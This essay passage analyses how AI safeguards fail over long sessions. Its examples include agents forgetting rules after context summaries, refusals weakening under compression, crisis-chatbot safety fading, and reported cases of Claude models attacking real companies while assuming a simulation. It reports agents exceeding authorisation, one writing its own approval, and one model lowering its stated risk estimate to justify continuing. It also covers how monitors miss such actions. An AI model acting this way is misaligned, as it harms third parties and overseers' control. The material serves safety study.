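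The researchers rescored two of the benchmarks, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. Ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, regardless of the number of compactions. The stricter scores fell from 0.03 below average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more, a fall that could not be seen in the ordinary scores. This does not prove that compaction caused the fall, because longer runs also offer more opportunities to cheat and there were few violations.

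Yue's test inbox probably had the same weakness. According to The Daily Star, she came to trust the agent after it handled small tasks there, but an inbox that fits inside the context window never triggers compaction. Weeks of good behaviour there were therefore no evidence of what the agent would do after losing part of its record.

### Permissions that nobody gave

A summary can also contain a permission or a restriction that the record does not support. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for both kinds of error in synthetic office and coding tasks, each with a separate ledger of what the agent was allowed to do. In one set of new tasks, AI readers confirmed invented restrictions in 1.2 per cent of one small open model's summaries and 2.4 per cent of another's, and false permissions in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. The true rates may be higher, since the readers saw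 only summaries that a simple program had flagged.

In one example, a manager approved a change and withdrew the approval two steps later, but the summary still listed the change as approved. The agent that continued from that summary made the change in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false permission with neutral filler, the agent never made the change. Across two sets of reruns, the same edit cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 out of 120. Chu chose that comparison after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 out of 48.

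An invented restriction in a summary usually makes an agent ask for approval it does not need, which is a safe error. A false permission can lead the agent to act without authorisation, and is harder to guard against than a missing rule. When Chu planted a false approval in a summary, adding the true permissions at the end only partly overrode it.

### Compressed requests and refusal

Some systems shorten text by encoding it as lists of numbers, which the model receives in place of the words. This can affect refusals that compaction does not affect. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, compressed entire requests with two kinds of encoder and sent the compressed versions to four small, older chat models.

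| Model | Encoder | Harmful requests refused as text | Refused after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

The encoders learn to preserve enough of a text for a model to reconstruct it, but their training doesn't reward them for preserving whatever triggers a refusal. In the two models with the ICAE encoder, activity along the refusal direction collapsed after compression. Adding a correction to the compressed numbers brought refusals back almost to their original level, so the models had not lost the ability to refuse.

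These results are counts of missing refusals, and some of the replies that didn't refuse may have been confused rather than harmful. Systems of this kind also normally compress a long document and leave the user's request as text. The experiment is a warning to anyone who plans to compress the request too, but it does not explain what happened to Yue, whose agent received ordinary text.

### Keeping the rule out of the summary

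The simplest remedy is to tell the summarising model to keep every standing instruction. Wang and colleagues tried this with two models on long chat records. The share of rules kept rose from 1 to 25 per cent for one model and from 3 to 38 per cent for the other, so both still left out most of the rules. Users can help by stating a rule emphatically or repeating it, but the benefit of repetition levels off.

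Chen's remedy is constraint pinning. The software stores the rules separately, never summarises them, and inserts them word for word after each compaction. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, so pinning did not make them overcautious. Putting a rule in the system message worked equally well, since most software keeps that message intact, but an instruction that a user types halfway through a session is not part of that message.

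Pinning has two weaknesses. First, a pinned rule is still text, so later text can override it. When Chen added a recent, fake operator message cancelling the pinned rules, violations rose from zero to 17 per cent. Labelling the rules as impossible to override reduced this to 10 per cent. Second, somebody has to recognise the rule to pin it.

Wang and colleagues automated that step. A small model reads each user message as it arrives and decides whether it contains an instruction that should still apply after the current request. If so, the model adds a one-sentence version to a list, which the software attaches to every later summary. The list captured 90 to 95 per cent of the rules in the three main settings. Models that received it chose the permitted action 93 to 96 per cent of the time, up from about 54 per cent.

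The extractor did worst on rules about actions, such as not sending emails, and missed about one in eight of them. It is also prompted to ignore instructions that apply only to the current task. Yue's instruction to wait concerned one inbox, so the extractor might have missed it. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the extractor adds rules to the list but does not remove them. A working version would need a way to lift a prohibition once the user gives permission.

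### Permission enforced by the tool

In the inbox experiment, the delete tool ran whenever the agent called it, so the agent's obedience was the only protection. The tool could instead hold each deletion until the user approves it on a separate screen. An agent that had lost the rule would still try to delete the emails, but the tool would block it. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of denying access by default, and it works much like the gate that *AuthGuard-R* puts between a language model and a robot's motors.

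| Remedy | If the summary drops the rule | If the agent disregards the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Better summarising prompt | Fails | Fails |
| Pinning | Works for rules somebody has pinned | Fails |
| Automatic extraction | Works for rules the extractor recognised | Fails |
| Approval enforced by the tool | Works | Works for the actions it covers |

Pinning and extraction remind the agent of the rule, whereas a tool that requires approval still works if the agent has forgotten it. The approval has to go directly from the user to the tool. Otherwise, an agent could write its own approval, as one did in the inbox experiment, and pass it to the tool. The tool also shouldn't decide by asking a model to search the conversation for a prohibition, since compaction may have removed it from there too.

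None of the three compaction studies measured how well such a tool works. It can block deletions, payments and outgoing messages, but it cannot enforce an instruction to work through a problem in a particular order. An agent with access to a command line may find another way to delete a file. People who have to approve hundreds of separate actions will stop reading them, so it is better to ask them to approve a single list of 300 emails than to send a request for each one.

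A simpler protection for a job like Yue's is to give the agent read-only access until she has seen its suggestions, since it does not need permission to delete anything just to suggest deletions. She also needs a stop button on her phone that ends the program, rather than one that sends the agent another message.

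## Long chatbot conversations with people in crisis

Summer Yue saw her emails disappearing and ran to her computer. Someone who is suicidal, psychotic or severely depressed may be less able to notice that a chatbot's replies have become harmful, or to look for help elsewhere. If the chatbot's safeguards also weaken during a long conversation, the person and the safeguards are impaired at the same time. Many people in crisis can still ring a friend or a helpline, though, and a telephone number may be enough for them.

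### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on 26 August, describes several layers of protection in ChatGPT. Since early 2023 the company had trained its models not to give self-harm instructions and to respond with empathy. ChatGPT referred people who expressed suicidal intent to a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. Separate classifiers blocked replies that went against the training. In very long sessions, ChatGPT suggested taking a break.

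OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the safety training may degrade as messages accumulate. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The company also said that its classifiers had let some content through because they rated it as less serious than it was. It did not publish a failure rate or say how long a conversation had to be before the safeguards became less reliable.

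"Degrade" is slightly misleading here, because a long conversation does not change the model's weights. A new chat therefore starts with the safety training at full strength, but it may not include the warning signs from the old one.

### The Raine lawsuit

On the same day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who had killed himself that April at 16. They alleged that ChatGPT had become his "suicide coach" and had isolated him from people close to him, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). He began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the complaint, as summarised in *Raine v. OpenAI* by the law firm Tyson & Mendes. Center for Humane Technology, which advised the family's lawyers, adds in its *Litigation Case Study* that ChatGPT allegedly kept asking him follow-up questions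 while self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold.

OpenAI contests these allegations. Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* reports that the company's defence cites misuse of ChatGPT and limits on its liability. The August statement mentions "recent heartbreaking cases" but does not name Adam Raine. Its general admission does not establish that the safeguards weakened in his conversations, or that this caused his death. If the allegation about the flags is true, it suggests a different fault, in which software detected the danger but no effective response followed.

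In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October, accusing the company of unfounded safety claims, though those complaints are also one side's account.

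### Why safety behaviour might fade

One explanation is that long conversations are unlike the data used in safety training. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, argue that developers train and test safety mostly on single prompts. They tested three open models against copies of themselves playing a persistent user with a harmful goal. A guard model judged 85 to 100 per cent of first replies safe, but only 15 to 44 per cent of replies by the 51st. The experiment does not establish the cause of this decline, because it did not include a model trained on long conversations for comparison. The results may also not apply to people in distress, who are not usually trying to defeat the safeguards.

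Another explanation is that early text influences the model less as a conversation grows, because the model must divide its attention among more tokens. The same happened to agents' rules in long sessions, even when no summary had deleted them. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds.

Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, tested a remedy that should work if this is right. They inserted 400 statements, with or without suicidal thoughts, after as many as 200 turns of psychotherapy and synthetic transcripts. Then 49 models and eight clinicians had to say which statements were suicidal. The researchers scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1:

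F1 = 2 × correct alarms ÷ (2 × correct alarms + false alarms + misses)

Scores fell in every family of models as conversations grew longer, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89 per cent of the loss in therapy transcripts, but only 38 per cent in adversarial ones. The weakening influence of instructions therefore seems to explain much of the decline in ordinary therapy conversations. However, safety training is in the weights rather than the conversation, so repeating instructions may do less to restore its effect. Eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians after 200 turns, so a safeguard can weaken during a conversation and remain better than one that stays constant.

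A model may also adapt to the tone of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in the activations, similar to the refusal direction, that separates a model's usual assistant manner from other characters it can play. The researchers ran 100 simulated conversations on each of four subjects, with three open models of 27 to 70 billion weights. The models stayed close to their usual manner when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness.

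The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on this axis, but only about 10 per cent of the change from the previous reply. A model's manner therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written, which is evidence against the idea that it gradually deteriorates. But the user's messages depend on what came before, so the user and the model can still both get worse as a conversation goes on.

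The researchers tested whether the drift matters by preventing it. Their method, activation capping, adjusts an activation *h* whenever its score along the axis *v* falls below a threshold τ:

*h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

If *v* has a length of one and the threshold is 5, the formula adds 2*v* to an activation that scores 3, raising its score to 5, and leaves an activation that scores 7 unchanged. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, the model recognised serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

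Capping also cut harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four ability tests. This is good evidence that a model's internal manner affects its safety, but the crisis examples are only a few simulations, run on models that were not among the most capable. Researchers have tested the second and third explanations by intervening, but the first is still a plausible inference.

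### Warning signs spread over a conversation

A model may also fail because no single message looks alarming. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as cooking or replying to a friend, and mentions five signs of trouble in passing. The signs appear either all together in message 21 or one at a time in messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21.

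Two of the support workers set the standard for each reply, from gently suggesting support to putting the person's safety before the task. They expected almost the same response however the signs arrived. The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations, including controls without any signs:

| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least gently suggested support, signs spread out |
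|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |

In the conversations outside the 3 per cent where GPT-5.5 met the standard, it usually suggested some support, but its response was weaker than the support workers wanted. Both versions of each conversation were 21 turns long, so length alone cannot explain the difference in results. Claude Opus 5 nearly always met the standard when the signs appeared together after 20 ordinary exchanges.

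A Claude model classified the replies, which could have favoured the two Claude models tested, but one of the researchers independently classified 80 replies and agreed closely with it. The test left out the extra instructions, classifiers and memory that commercial chatbots use, so those products may do better.

In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the public versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao on eight five-turn scenarios of rising suicide risk. Two trained raters, who did not know which model had written each reply, judged whether it recommended suitable help in time. The chatbots did so in 12 of 24 cases in ordinary conversation, in 10 when they saw only the latest message, and in 21 when the researchers gathered the user's messages into one prompt and asked the chatbot to consider them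 all. That instruction may account for part of the gain, and ChatGPT did equally well with the ordinary conversation and the gathered messages.

Models do much better when distress is the subject of the conversation. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models on 200 simulated patients, in conversations of up to 20 turns. GPT-5.5 got the highest overall score, about 99 out of 100, from an automated judge that matched the consensus of clinicians on 94 per cent of items. The same model met the support workers' standard in only 3 per cent of conversations about dinner and messages to friends. The two tests score different things, but someone who hides distress among ordinary requests seems to get much less protection than someone who talks about it openly.

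Recognising a crisis does not guarantee a useful reply. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 chatbots on 718 conversations written by clinicians, who also set the criteria for a good answer. A panel of three models graded the replies. In 35 per cent of the conversations where a chatbot fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. Average scores were 74.2 per cent for single messages and 68.5 per cent for longer exchanges, but the longer exchanges were different conversations and may have been harder. Nearly all of them had only three user messages.

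*The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, 2026) tested three models in extended mental-health dialogues. The models overstepped safety boundaries after 9.2 turns on average when the pressure followed a fixed script, and after 4.6 when it adapted to their replies. Harmful replies can also come early. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), 55 per cent of them came in the first two stages of a simulated crisis, while the signs were still indirect.

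### OpenAI's later measurements

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports OpenAI's claim that the updated GPT-5 is over 95 per cent reliable in longer, more difficult conversations. Aigazine's *OpenAI's GPT-5 October Update* describes a chart in which the August version became less safe as chats lengthened, while the October version stayed close to 100 per cent.

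In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported a further gain, a 50 per cent improvement in the rate of safe responses in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rate for these tests. They must have been harder than the earlier ones or measured something else, because a rate of 95 per cent cannot rise by half. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the company chose difficult cases for the earlier tests and that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The figures are evidence of progress, but they do not show how often ChatGPT still responds unsafely in long conversations.

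### Which safeguards need the person to act

Better tests on long conversations ask nothing of the user, but they help only if the developer repairs what they find before release. During a crisis, protection depends on other measures, some of which OpenAI was only planning or considering in August 2025:

| Measure | What the person must do in the crisis | What else must work |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline number | Call or write | The model must offer it |
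| Suggestion to take a break | Stop | The software must notice the long session |
| Ready-made message to a trusted contact | Send it | The contact must respond |
| Automatic alert to a parent or contact | Nothing, if the link already exists | Detection, and a helpful response |
| Switch to another model | Nothing | Detection, and a safer second model |
| Review by a trained person | Nothing | Detection, and a way to reach the user |

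Like the Admiralty lifebelt, a hotline number protects someone who can still make an effort. An automatic alert is closer to a self-righting lifejacket, but people must agree to it beforehand, and many who later need it may never sign up.

OpenAI began testing automatic switching between models in September 2025. The system may pass sensitive messages to a model designed to handle them more carefully, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, reproduced in Willison (2025). The switch is made message by message and is temporary. If it depends too heavily on the latest message, a person who reveals distress gradually may never trigger it.

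OpenAI's safety summaries, introduced in May 2026, address this weakness. A specially trained model writes short notes about earlier signs of serious danger, and ChatGPT can use them in later chats for a limited time. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Factual errors in the notes matter because they could affect how ChatGPT treats someone in a later conversation.

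Switching, alerts and human review all depend on detection, so one missed sign can disable all three, a common-cause failure. Separate detectors reduce that risk. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes Ash, a mental health chatbot trained to respond to suicide risk, with an independent classifier as a second layer. The paper reports an audit of 10,000 real sessions, in which a judging model flagged 576 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The classifier had caught 300 of them. Clinicians reviewed the other 276 and confirmed 45 as cases the classifier had missed. In 42 of those, the chatbot itself had given the person a crisis line. The audit could not count cases that both the classifier and the judging model missed.

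*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that another separate safety layer performed about as well in conversations of 11 to 18 turns as in shorter ones. This result is encouraging, but 18 turns is brief compared with months of daily use.

### Privacy, false alarms and human help

Clinicians found no sign of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 231 of the 276 Ash sessions they reviewed. Showing someone a hotline number they don't need does little harm, but an unnecessary call to a parent or the police could frighten them and teach them to hide their distress. If a user is being abused at home, the parent or partner who receives an alert may also be the abuser.

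In August 2025 OpenAI said that human reviewers could refer imminent threats against other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. The choice was defensible, but rescue then depended largely on the person in danger seeking help. Peart and colleagues suggest an optional mode that tracks signs of distress across conversations, after telling the user what it will store. They also warn that a more sensitive model may start interrupting people over one late night, and recommend testing it on harmless remarks too.

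A human reviewer can telephone someone or send help, which a model can do only if somebody has connected it to such a service, but the reviewer may also misread the danger. Peart and colleagues cite a British inquiry into 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88 per cent of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

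Ending the conversation is not a reliable safe state either. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk accumulated. Clinicians advise the opposite, because withdrawal can feel like abandonment. In a British poll that Peart and colleagues cite, 20 per cent of people who used chatbots for their mental health said this had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 11 per cent said they had received harmful information about suicide. It seems better for a chatbot to stay in the conversation, ask directly about safety and offer a human contact, and to alert other people only on stronger evidence of danger.

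## Agents that took real systems for a simulation

An agent with its training and instructions intact can still do harm because it is wrong about its situation. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left the internet connected.

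The fullest account is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Each model was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, which requires breaking into a fictional company's machine and retrieving a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic uses these exercises to find out what a model can do before release, so it runs them without the filters that stop customers from using Claude for hacking.

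### What happened in the four tests

The same outside company, Irregular, built all four tests. The seven runs involved each lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

| Model | What led it outside the test | What it did to real systems | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Took control of a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | The model used up its allowance of tokens |
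| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | The test shut down its target after 24 hours | Broke into one company's system and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
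| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a route to the flag through PyPI, a public library of software | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

Anthropic believes all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. PyPI removed the package within an hour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first disclosure, rated the Opus 4.7 incident the most damaging because the model reached several hundred rows of a real company's data.

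These failures went unnoticed for weeks or months. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI reported on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 runs, missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which dated from January. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious.

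### One mistake behind two failures

Anthropic thinks none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open.

Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access because it believed this itself, and it left the filters off because it assumed that the models could reach only fictional targets. The open connection therefore led to a common-cause failure, which exposed real companies, made the models' briefing false and removed the justification for running without filters.

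The instructions also did not list the machines the models were allowed to attack. Such a list would still have been correct after the isolation failed, unlike the statement about the internet.

Other companies had similar accidents. In August Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked a third party's system after an independent testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini models had entered real companies' systems during tests, The Indian Express reported. Closing accidental connections would not prevent every such case. In a UK AI Security Institute test, the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and it took unauthorised actions there, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment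 and security efforts* (2026).

### How the models treated signs that the systems were real

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI's defences against automated sign-ups looked like the real internet, and that publishing the package there would be a real attack and "NOT okay". In the next step it decided that it was probably in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When real security scanners installed the package, it treated them as scripted characters in the exercise.

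To test whether the model could have interpreted this evidence correctly, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to have come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1 per cent of its actions.

The researchers also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that it might be in up to 88 per cent of answers. Within about 200 actions, that figure fell to 15 per cent. It fell almost to zero after the record was first compacted into a summary, then rose to about 40 per cent after the second compaction. The summaries may have affected which doubts the model carried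 forward, much as they affect which instructions an agent keeps, but Anthropic did not test this.

The internal research model made more effort to find out where it was, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. It concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. Fresh copies of the model judged 66 per cent of that evidence to be real, compared with 31 per cent in the original run.

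Opus 4.7 wrote that it had reached a real website with real users, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75 per cent of the time. When they then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's system, it conceded every time that it had none.

Anthropic identifies two faults in the models' behaviour. The first is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. The second is recklessness, a tendency to continue the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in these four cases, no coordination between models and no goal other than the flag. Tools that interpret activations gave weak hints of unspoken doubt. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the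 tools detected a sign that the model registered those surroundings as real. These tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

### Whether the models acted reasonably

In July, Anthropic wrote that the models had "arguably reasonably" taken the real systems for simulations, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary for the security company Sophos, McKerchar draws the same lesson from these incidents as from OpenAI's breach, which he had described as mainly about containment. TechSpot reports that by the end of August, Anthropic was admitting both that there had been a "failure of operational security" and that its models were not "perfectly aligned".

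Several facts support the July view. A capture-the-flag exercise instructs the model to attack, and designers make these exercises realistic, so a convincing target may not be real. The people running the test had told the models that there was no internet. Many of Claude's training environments are also simulations, so its guess that it is in one has usually been right.

The gap between 79 and 1 per cent also exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies saw each result without the false briefing and the researchers asked them directly whether it was real. A person would also discount some of this evidence if the organisers had assured them that the exercise was sealed.

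But if Mythos 5 was acting reasonably on a false belief, changing the belief should have changed its actions. The researchers replayed the moment just before it committed to its plan and added signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which it wrote that they might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it took actions outside the test stayed at about 45 per cent. Only a line stating outright that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22 per cent of replays.

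The briefing therefore explains why the models began acting this way but not why Mythos 5 continued. It also does not excuse Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as real. The lenient view best fits the early version of Opus 4.6, which tried to give up eight times. Anthropic is less concerned about that model than about the others, although the model never questioned whether it had permission.

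In July Anthropic also took some comfort from the fact that the research model had stopped on its own. But when the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays, so the original outcome seems to have been lucky. If every ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, it would still be attacking after 100 actions in 57 per cent of cases (0.945¹⁰). If the chances are not independent, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

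### Acting under doubt

If a model behaves recklessly only when it thinks nothing is real, its restraint depends on its ability to tell a simulation from the world. When it mistakes the world for a simulation, it loses that restraint but may otherwise be working perfectly, so it can do as much damage as a model with no restraint at all. More realistic tests could make this mistake more likely, because the real world would then look more like a test.

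Anthropic's newer models still show this pattern. In 150 runs of a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the rules, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every run where Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 took such an action, the model had written that its surroundings were simulated. These two models reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5, and were less likely to do harm after reaching it.

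They were also correct, because the exercise was a simulation. When a model recognizes a test, the test cannot fully show what the model would do if it were mistaken about its situation. Edgar Pask had a similar problem with conscious volunteers, who could not show what a lifejacket did for an unconscious man.

One possible rule for acting under doubt is to weigh the benefit of an action against the harm it would do if the systems were real:

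proceed only if benefit > *p* × harm

where *p* is the probability that the systems are real. Suppose finding the flag is worth 1 unit and breaking into a real company costs 100. At *p* = 5 per cent, the expected harm is 5 units, so the model should stop. It may proceed only if *p* is below 1 per cent.

The weakness of this rule is that the model supplies *p* and can adjust it to get a particular result. In one exchange, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for that probability and it gave 5 per cent. When they asked why it was continuing in that case, it lowered the figure to "1 to 2% or less", which is about where the rule in this example would allow it to continue.

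A more reliable rule would be based on whether the model has permission to touch a system, rather than on whether the system is real, and would treat missing permission as a refusal, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The test would remain useful because the model could still attack the machines named in the exercise without limits. It would have to leave every other machine alone, even if it was certain that they were fake.

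The replays suggest that such a rule could work. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69 per cent of unaltered replays, and in 67 per cent when the researchers added a record showing that the business was years old. When a notice on the company's system prohibited access, the figure fell to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model read material without altering anything or breaking in. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the figure to zero.

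However, stating the rule once is not enough. When a reminder to attack only the named machines was the last thing in the record, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in only 40 per cent. Software that checks each action against a list of permitted machines would not depend on how recently the rule was stated.

The model also needs an acceptable way to fail. The early Opus 4.6 had a command for giving up, but it did not work. When the researchers told the research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of losing its target. Stopping is safe in an exercise like this because the only loss is a test result.

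Developers can also train models to accept failure. Anthropic has built training tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately and reward the model only for accepting failure. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with more such tasks averaged 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10 (most biased), compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. As with other alignment training, it is uncertain how far the improvement extends to situations unlike those in training.

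### Protection that does not depend on the model's beliefs

A monitor can make the same mistake as the model it checks. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 transcript through an existing monitor that reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50 per cent. But the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it was doing, so hiding the reasoning from monitors is not a general solution.

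Isolating a model from the internet works whatever the model believes, as long as the isolation holds. In October, Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reported that OpenAI was adopting this measure, after the company had its own series of incidents. OpenAI explained its approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. According to a detailed summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI does not think it can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It puts three barriers between a model in training and the internet, and has its strongest models try to break through them. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, software stops the job automatically.

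An automatic stop of this kind would probably have prevented the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about its 30th action and published the package at about its 1,400th. Stopping a model at first contact does not require judging whether it is doing anything wrong or whether it knows it is on the real internet.

OpenAI has reason not to rely on isolation alone. In July its models bypassed controls meant to keep them offline and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 20 September an agent in training found another gap and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but 日本時事新聞 reports that the job was not stopped for two and a half hours.

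The company has since introduced a central system for halting research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* gives a limit of 35 seconds between the decision to intervene and the end of the model's output. Each time a job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The software stores recent permissions for a short time, which causes the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again. Like Westinghouse's brake, the system fails closed, because jobs need a continuing signal to run.

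The 35-second limit starts only once a person or monitoring program decides to stop the job. In September, most of the delay came before that decision. According to Fortune (2026), the monitoring that OpenAI described in August was designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and give them another 30 to rule out a false alarm. A faster switch helps little if people take an hour to decide to use it, so the automatic stop for internet contact may matter more than the 35-second limit.

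Halting a model also does not undo what it has already done. If Anthropic had halted Mythos 5 the moment the model published its package, the package would have stayed online, and other companies' computers could have installed it until PyPI took it down.

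## Robotaxis whose fallback was to pull over or stop

Unlike a halted research model, which sits idle on a server, a halted car is still on the road and may be in somebody's way. Designers of driverless cars therefore have to decide where a car should stop as well as when.

When a robotaxi cannot or should not finish its trip, it aims for what the engineering body SAE International calls a minimal risk condition. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. It is the car's safe state, as refusal is meant to be a language model's. The name is misleading because the risk need not be minimal, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Koopman also notes that SAE's document explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

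A car can reach this condition in several ways, and some faults do not require it to stop at once. Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023. It sorted faults into five "degraded states", according to how much driving ability the car had left:

| State | What had gone wrong | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless hidden fault | Worked until the end of the shift |
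| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finished its trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and went back for repair |
| 3 | A fault that put its driving at risk | Pulled over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Switched to a backup and slowed to a stop, steering clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Braked quickly to a stop in its lane |

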